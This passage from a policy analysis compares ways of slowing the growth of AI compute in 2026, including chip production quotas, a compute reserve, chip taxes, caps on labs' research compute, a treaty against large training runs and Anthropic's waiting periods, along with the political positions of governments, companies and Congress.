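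A government that subsidizes chip factories mainly to secure its supply can still move production home under a quota by taking a larger share of the fixed total. But every new factory would then cause a dispute over which other country must produce less.

Some governments might support a quota because it could bring them revenue. When Trump agreed to H200 sales to China, he demanded 25% of the revenue for the American government. An auction of production allowances could raise far more. But if the United States ran the auction and kept the proceeds, Taiwan and South Korea would have little reason to take part. They would probably insist on a share of the proceeds, or on allowances for their own companies.

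### The responses of Trump and Xi

Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's appeal. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he said the government could add some guardrails, but blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". A week later he wrote that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He thinks existing criminal and civil law can deal with AI's dangers.

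Trump also sided publicly with Nvidia. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reports that he phoned Huang during a conference appearance, called the fear of AI a hoax and described data centres as the oil of the next 20 to 25 years. Huang praised him for sticking to this view when polls showed most people disagreed. A quota would need an American president willing to restrain Nvidia, and Trump is one of its strongest allies.

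President Xi Jinping sounded more open to limits. At the White House on 24 September, he said AI should always remain "under human control", while Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). But Xi's wording doesn't commit China to making fewer chips. China objects to American export controls because they restrict its access to chips, and its government is trying to expand production at home. Less than two weeks before his White House remarks, Xi had offered to support an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to Raj's *Xi proposes open-source AI, manufacturing push* (2026).

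The Trump-Xi summit produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents but no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments planned another exchange in November. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

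A production quota would count as aggressive action because it would fix each country's share of a resource that both consider essential to their power. An incident channel, by contrast, wouldn't require either to give anything up. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Amodei himself concedes that a limit the two countries could verify may not be achievable.

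### AI companies and cloud providers

Companies that already own many chips would see them rise in value under a quota. Suppose a cloud company rents out 100,000 H100s on one-year contracts. If rents rose by 65 cents an hour per chip, as they did in the 2025–26 shortage, the company would take in an extra $570 million a year once it had renewed all its contracts.

But the largest owners of chips are also the largest buyers. In the running example, with a price elasticity of 1, buyers in the first year of the freeze spend as much on new chips as they would have without the freeze, but get 100 units instead of 250. Amazon and Microsoft would earn more from the chips they already have, but their cloud businesses could no longer grow as planned. Whether they gained overall would depend on how much of the higher price they could pass on to customers.

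AI developers that rent most of their compute would fare worse, because they would pay higher rents without owning the assets that gained value. A quota could still protect the biggest of them from new competitors, who would struggle to get any chips. The clearest winners would be the cloud companies that gained from the 2026 shortage, if they had only modest plans to expand. These companies are much smaller than Microsoft or Amazon, and their support for a quota would have less political influence.

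Several AI companies now support slowing AI, but few have publicly supported limiting chip output. Amodei's plan relies mainly on outside evaluators and rules about what models can do, and he considers limits on training compute easier to game. He does want to stop China from getting advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Anthropic took a similar position in 2025, when it supported the AI Diffusion Rule and asked the government to lower the threshold below which orders needed no licence. Such controls are meant to preserve an American lead, and they leave American companies free to buy as many chips as they can.

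OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also slowed some of the company's development in September. He wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". A developer can take this view and still want more chips, since it needs them to serve customers and run safety experiments. A quota would restrict both uses. Rules on dangerous capabilities would largely not affect a lab's ordinary business, so AI companies that want a slowdown will probably continue to prefer such rules to a quota.

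### Other possible supporters

The economist Bruce Yandle observed in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that regulations tend to last when some supporters have moral reasons and others profit. For example, Baptists supported American laws against Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they removed legal competition. A compute quota has potential moral supporters among people who fear advanced AI, but it lacks an organised group of companies that would profit from it.

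Memory makers could come to support a quota in another slump, when it might save them from selling at a loss. Makers of phones and laptops might also gain, since the memory they buy would probably get cheaper. Apple and Dell belong to the trade group that objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, but that is weak evidence of how they would view a quota, since the rule would have freed little or no memory for their products. Device makers would still have to weigh cheaper memory against the risk that regulators would extend the limits to consumer devices.

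Producers outside the quota would benefit most. Huawei, if it had the capacity, could sell to customers that Nvidia was no longer allowed to supply. Beijing therefore has an interest in other countries adopting a quota that China doesn't join, and American opponents would point this out.

### The public and Congress

In October 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The poll had no question about chip quotas, and someone who wants AI to develop more slowly might prefer safety tests, a ban on certain systems or fewer AI features at work. Support for a quota might also fall if people heard that it could make AI services more expensive, or rise if they heard that it could make laptops cheaper.

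Some opponents of data centres might support a quota, since it would slow building everywhere. Superville and Tang describe growing alarm in both parties about lost farmland, water supplies and electricity bills, and many communities have tried to block construction. But residents who object to a nearby data centre can get what they want if the developer moves it elsewhere, so many of them have no particular reason to want fewer chips worldwide.

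Some members of Congress are concerned about AI, but this has not led to a law. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) describes Congress as divided and inactive, and considers significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to an article in the magazine Reason that November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. None of these measures would limit chip production, but a long pause would probably reduce demand for AI chips, so chipmakers would also have reason to oppose the bill.

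In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. So even the legislators most worried about AI are concentrating on software. Advocates of a quota would have to persuade them that chips are easier to control, and that this justifies a fight with chipmakers as well as AI labs.

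## Other ways to slow the growth of compute

Instead of limiting chip production, a government that wanted to slow AI could tax AI chips, buy them and hold some back, or restrict how AI labs use the chips they own. How these options compare with a quota depends on how much they slow AI, how they affect prices, who gains or loses money, and whether they discourage new factories.

### A compute reserve

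Sastry and colleagues proposed the compute reserve in the same paper as the quota. A government or group of governments would buy most or all of the leading manufacturers' most advanced AI chips at the market price. In the United States, the Defense Production Act might provide the legal basis, because it lets the Department of Defense place orders that suppliers must fill first.

The reserve would then control how fast the chips reached users, by reselling them or renting out computing time. It could use the chips it was still holding for graphics rendering, low-risk AI projects or an international research project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. It could also refuse to supply large numbers of chips to buyers it hadn't vetted.

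Officials might review the evidence every six months. In the paper's example, they decide that AI is moving somewhat too fast for society to adapt. Customers then receive half of what they ordered in the previous six months, and the reserve buys the other half and holds it for at least another six months. Officials could also publish safety targets for labs to meet before the next release.

Holding half of each order for six months would do little by itself. If output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, users would receive about 18% fewer chips in any half-year, equivalent to a delay of less than three months. To match a freeze in the running example, the reserve would have to hold back 150 of the 250 units made in the first year and 3,806 of the 3,906 made in the fourth.

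The advantage over a quota is that chipmakers sell everything they produce, so the $20 billion factory in the earlier illustration would run at full capacity and pay for itself. But that would take about seven years of sales, and few governments fix their budgets that far ahead, so chipmakers would probably want long-term purchase contracts before they built anything.

A reserve that releases 100 units has much the same effect on the prices users pay as a quota of 100, because users bid for the same number of chips. Sastry and colleagues expect the reserve's own demand to raise prices too, although they note that such a large buyer might negotiate lower prices.

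Who pays for the reserve depends on how it sells its chips. Suppose it buys the first year's 250 units for 1 each and resells 100 to the highest bidders. If the price elasticity of demand, e, is 1, those chips sell for 2.5 each and the reserve gets back the 250 it spent. With e at 0.5, it takes in 625. With e at 2, it takes in only 158 and loses more than a third of its money. So chip users rather than taxpayers could pay for the reserve, unless buyers are very sensitive to price. In the six-monthly example, if customers buy their half directly from the manufacturer, the reserve earns nothing from those sales and needs public money to buy the other half.

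At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia sells about $430 billion of data-centre products a year. Buying half of six months' sales from Nvidia alone would tie up around $108 billion, nearly three times what the CHIPS Act set aside for manufacturing.

Stored chips also lose value as better ones appear. If computing power gets 30% cheaper each year, chips worth $108 billion lose about $18 billion in six months. Using them for low-risk work could recover some of that. Scarcity might also limit the loss, since old H100s held their value in the 2025–26 shortage. But prices would fall again whenever the reserve released a lot of chips.

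The hoard itself may be a bigger problem than its cost. After four years of releasing 100 units a year in the running example, the reserve would hold about 5,940 units, ten times as much as everyone else combined. A government that gave up on the slowdown, or wanted an AI project of its own, could use those chips as soon as it had the data centres and electricity to run them. Within days, it could redirect any chips that were already running low-risk work.

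Sastry and colleagues also worry about this kind of power. They note that societies rarely let officials set the pace of an entire technical field, and that a reserve could give too much influence to its member states or the individuals who run it. They cite central banks as evidence that public bodies can manage the supply of something important. But central banks mostly influence how much credit is available and leave commercial banks to choose the borrowers, whereas a reserve's officials could choose which AI companies got chips.

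### A tax on AI chips

A tax on chips would make their price more predictable than a quota would, but the government wouldn't know how many chips people would buy. If it knew the demand for chips exactly, it could get the same result either way. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, analyzes which method does less damage when the government has to guess.

The answer depends on two slopes. One is how quickly the value of an extra chip to buyers falls as output rises (b). The other is how quickly the harm from an extra chip rises (h). If both change in straight lines, the average advantage of a tax over a quota is

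σ² × (b − h) / (2b²)

where σ² is the variance of demand, a measure of how far it may differ from the government's forecast. A tax is better if b is larger than h, and a quota is better if h is larger.

Suppose competing firms make chips for 20 each and sell them at cost plus any tax. The government expects the price to be 100 minus the number sold, but the 100 is equally likely to be 80 or 120. It wants average output of 40 chips and can set either a quota of 40 or a tax of 40 per chip.

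If every chip does 40 of harm, the tax leads to the best output whether demand is weak or strong. Buyers take 20 chips when demand is weak and 60 when it is strong, and in both cases the last chip is worth exactly what it costs plus the harm it does. The quota allows too many chips in the first case and too few in the second. If the harm per chip instead rises by 2 with each chip, reaching 40 at the fortieth, the best output is about 33 chips when demand is weak and 47 when it is strong. Output under the tax still varies from 20 to 60, which is much too wide a range.

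| Harm from an extra chip | Average loss with the quota | Average loss with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Always 40 | 200 | 0 |
| Rises by 2 with each chip | 67 | 267 |

(The losses are measured against the best output a government could have chosen if it had known demand in advance.)

Nobody knows at what level of compute, if any, an AI catastrophe would become possible. If that threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, each extra chip adds a similar small chance of crossing it. The expected harm per chip is then nearly constant, which favours a tax. If the threshold were known, the harm from extra chips would jump there, and a quota just below it would be much safer than a tax.

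The danger also depends more on the installed stock than on any single year's output. Economists use a similar argument for carbon taxes, because one year's emissions add little to the carbon dioxide already in the air. The argument is weaker for AI chips, since the latest year's output makes up about 60% of the stock at current growth rates. If annual output were frozen, that share would fall to 18% after four years, so the case for a tax would improve with time.

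Demand for chips is also very hard to predict. A tax that doubled the price would cut purchases by 29% if the price elasticity of demand, e, were 0.5, by half if e were 1 and by 75% if e were 2. A government could adjust the rate as it saw the results, but a year at the wrong rate matters when output more than doubles every year.

A tax also has to keep up with growth, which a one-year comparison leaves out. With e at 1, a tax that doubles the price halves sales once, and then they grow 2.5 times a year as before. The tax delays the growth of compute by about nine months, however long it lasts. To match a freeze, the tax would have to rise every year, until by the fourth year chips cost 39 times what they otherwise would. Legislators would have to vote for enormous increases every year or hand the decision to an agency, whereas a quota gets tighter each year without a new vote. That seems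 a stronger argument for a quota than the arguments about thresholds, at least if the aim is a delay of several years.

The revenue from a tax goes to the government, as it does when a government auctions production allowances. A tax that doubled prices would raise about $215 billion a year from Nvidia's data-centre customers at current sales if e were 1. Countries in the supply chain would have to agree on who collected it.

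Chipmakers would do worse under a tax than under a quota with free allowances. With a tax of 40 per chip, the monopolist in the earlier example would halve its output to 20 chips and raise the price from 60 to 80, so it would absorb half of the tax. Its profit would fall from 1,600 to 400, compared with 1,200 under a quota of 20 with free allowances. A tax would also reduce the need for new factories, but a company that expected demand to keep growing could still build one and use all of it.

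Other writers have proposed taxes on the use of chips, but some are too small to slow the growth of compute. Bornstein and Bedi mention a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity. For a GPU that draws 1,000 watts, this would be 5.2 cents an hour, about 2% of the price of renting an H100 in March 2026. They object that the tax would penalise data centres with clean power and encourage companies to move abroad. They find a "token tax" on the text that AI models generate for customers more promising, because it would penalise wasteful use.

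### A quota with a price ceiling

A government could also combine a quota with a tax. It would issue a set number of tradable allowances, but promise to sell more at a fixed price if the market price rose that high. The quota would then work like a tax. California's carbon market has had a price ceiling of this kind since 2021.

In the worked example with rising harm, suppose the government issues 40 allowances, sells extra ones for 50 each and buys them back for 30 each. Output rises to 50 when demand is strong and falls to 30 when demand is weak. The average loss drops to about 17, far below the loss from either the quota or the tax alone.

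A ceiling would protect buyers from extreme prices in a boom, but over several years it could undo most of the slowdown. Suppose regulators freeze output in the running example, e is 1, and the ceiling stops chips from costing more than three times what they would without a quota. The freeze holds in the first year, but by the second the price reaches the ceiling, and output then grows 2.5 times a year again. After four years the delay is about 1.1 years instead of 2.7, if algorithmic progress slows along with compute. Growing output would also make factories worth building again. A government that wanted the longer delay would have to raise the ceiling every year, which would bring the same repeated political fights as a tax.

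### What "AI Cap-and-Trade" would limit

Bornstein and Bedi propose allowances for the electrical power that large AI companies use for inference, which means running finished models for customers. Their proposal would not limit chips or training, although the paper's title suggests a compute quota with trading. They reject a cap on all computing for AI development as "harsh, unrealistic, and detrimental to state-of-the-art research".

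Companies above a certain size would receive free allowances each year according to a formula:

allowances = computing done × benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is a target for the power used per operation, and the assistance factor lets officials favour or penalise particular companies. Suppose the benchmark is 90% of the industry average. A company of average efficiency that uses 100 units of power receives 90 and has to buy 10 more. A rival that does the same work with 80 units also receives 90, and can sell the spare 10.

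If both companies double their computing, both allocations eventually double too. The scheme therefore limits power per operation, but the total can keep growing. Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would compute less under the scheme than without it. In their model, each operation costs a company its running cost, a, plus the price, b, at which it could have sold the allowance. But the proof treats a company's allowances as fixed. If more computing this year brings more allowances later, the incentive to cut back is weaker.

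The scheme could backfire as a way to slow AI. It would raise the cost of serving customers but not the cost of research, so labs would have a reason to move chips into research.

### Limits on how labs use compute

The AI Futures Project proposed nearly the opposite in August 2026. Leading American AI companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on running models for outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable.

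The publication requirement is meant to discourage companies from disguising capability research as safety work. Much research improves both, and a regulator would struggle to tell which is which. A company that has to publish its code and results pays the full cost of any disguised capability research but shares the benefit with its competitors. Too much openness could make the safety work less useful, though, because companies would not want to run it on their newest secret methods. The proposal therefore starts with a safety minimum of about 5% and raises it as auditors learn what works. The AI Futures Project assumes that safety work would still yield enough useful ideas to equal another 5% of compute spent on capability.

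Companies could also cheat through their customers, for example by getting an outside firm to generate training data and buying it back. The companies would have to agree not to buy such data or train on their customers' data, and auditors with the same access as senior employees would check that they complied.

A later version drops the separate minimums and caps capability research directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping this research at 15% of a lab's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Their example assumes a lab that spends 64% of its compute on capability research. A rough calculation gives a similar delay. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3, and a lab whose total compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has, would return to its earlier level of research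 compute in about a year.

That delay would begin at once, whereas a freeze on chip output delays research by only about half a year in its first year. But a cap on the share of compute, like a fixed tax, sets research back once and then lets it grow with the lab's total compute, while a quota slows the growth of that total.

The effect on prices would also be very different. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a lab cuts capability research to about 20%, and the share of its compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, so AI services would probably get cheaper. Labs would have more to sell but might earn less per unit, so they might order somewhat fewer chips. Chipmakers would still keep most of their sales, so they would still have most of their reason to build factories.

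This approach requires much closer inspection. Counting chips at a few factories is fairly simple, but an auditor inside a lab has to know what hundreds of thousands of chips are doing. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly all limits on AI research need audited records of how chips are used, because a company can always do forbidden work on computers nobody is watching. In the web edition of the reallocation proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that basic records would not withstand determined cheating, but that further measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a lab's total compute, a lab with a 15% cap could secretly do 40% more capability research than the rules allow.

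### A treaty against large training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would go much further. It would ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Leading models exceeded the upper limit in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

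Owners could not keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would need about two years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster of that size could not easily break the ban. Governments would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones, using purchase records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers.

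The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which its drafters regret but consider unavoidable. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a limit that is safe today would eventually be too high, and even home computers would become dangerous. Better algorithms would weaken a chip quota in the same way.

If the treaty held, it would slow AI more than any quota under discussion, potentially for decades. It would remove the demand for chips to train larger models, so chips would probably get cheaper, but people would still need chips to run existing models. Chipmakers and labs would lose sales, and fewer factories would be worth building, though no law would forbid them. The drafters acknowledge costs to industry and financial markets, and say the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

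They also considered getting rid of chips, an idea close to the proposal to dismantle the supply chain. If existing chips and factories were gone, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could still use today's AI safely, and they accept that this could let a violator move faster.

### Anthropic's waiting period and training delay

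Anthropic has begun to slow its own work in a small way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The essay proposes a law with risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, and limits on the pace of development. Under one of those limits, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve the next generation.

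Anthropic itself will wait 14 days. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Safety and security teams can still use a new model during the 14 days, and Anthropic describes its voluntary steps as experiments, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026).

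The delays look modest in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports these median estimates, which assume the waiting periods apply throughout the takeoff.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
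| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would have an effect of only two or three days, which is probably a slight underestimate. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two results agree closely, but they are not independent evidence because they come from the same forecasting model.

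*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week wait could lose Anthropic its place in the race yet hardly change when the industry as a whole reaches dangerous capabilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even over six more generations of models, the waits would add up to only 84 days.

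Longer waits would matter more. The AI Futures Project proposed in August that companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that caps on research compute slow AI immediately, while waiting periods slow it more over the long run. It recommends using both if politically feasible.

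### The chips that keep accumulating

These limits on use don't stop the installed stock of chips from growing, so they share Plan A's "dry tinder" problem. If the rules collapsed, a lab that had cut capability research from 64% to 15% of its compute could reverse the change in days, and it would have far more chips than under a quota. The AI Futures Project thinks the problem is less serious for domestic rules, which might not last long in any case.

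Domestic rules probably can't last long because of China. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted, China would catch up in about a year, while the treaty's drafters estimate around six months. A quota at TSMC and the memory makers would slow every company that depends on them, wherever it is based.

However, the growing stock of chips makes a slowdown easier for an American government to accept. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the country's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. Limits on use would preserve that advantage, while a quota that China didn't join would erode it. But the growing stock would also make a slowdown more dangerous if it failed.

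A government could both cap research compute and set a quota on chip production. The cap would work in the first year, when a quota has little effect. A loose quota would keep the stock of chips from growing so fast that the cap became dangerous to lift. But the government would have to win political support for two policies and run two systems of inspection.

| Option | Does it slow AI? | Effect on prices | Who gains or loses money | Effect on new factories |
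|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute quota | Weakly at first, then strongly | Chips cost much more | Holders of allowances gain; buyers lose | Strongly discourages them |
| Compute reserve | As much as a quota, until it releases its chips | Users pay about as much as under a quota | Chipmakers keep their sales; users or taxpayers pay | Little, if chipmakers trust it to keep buying |
| Tax on AI chips | Once, unless the rate keeps rising | Chips cost more | Governments gain; buyers and chipmakers lose | Discourages some |
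| Quota with a price ceiling | Less than a plain quota once prices reach the ceiling | Chips cost more, up to a limit | As under a quota, but governments also sell extra allowances | Discourages fewer than a plain quota |
| AI cap-and-trade | Hardly, and it could speed up research | AI services may cost more | Efficient companies gain; inefficient ones lose | Little |
| Cap on labs' research compute | Quickly, by perhaps a year | AI services probably cost less | Customers gain; labs may lose | Little |
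| Treaty against large training runs | The most, if limits on algorithms hold | Chips probably cost less | Labs and chipmakers lose | Discourages them by reducing demand |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | By a few weeks | Almost none | Anthropic bears a small cost | None |
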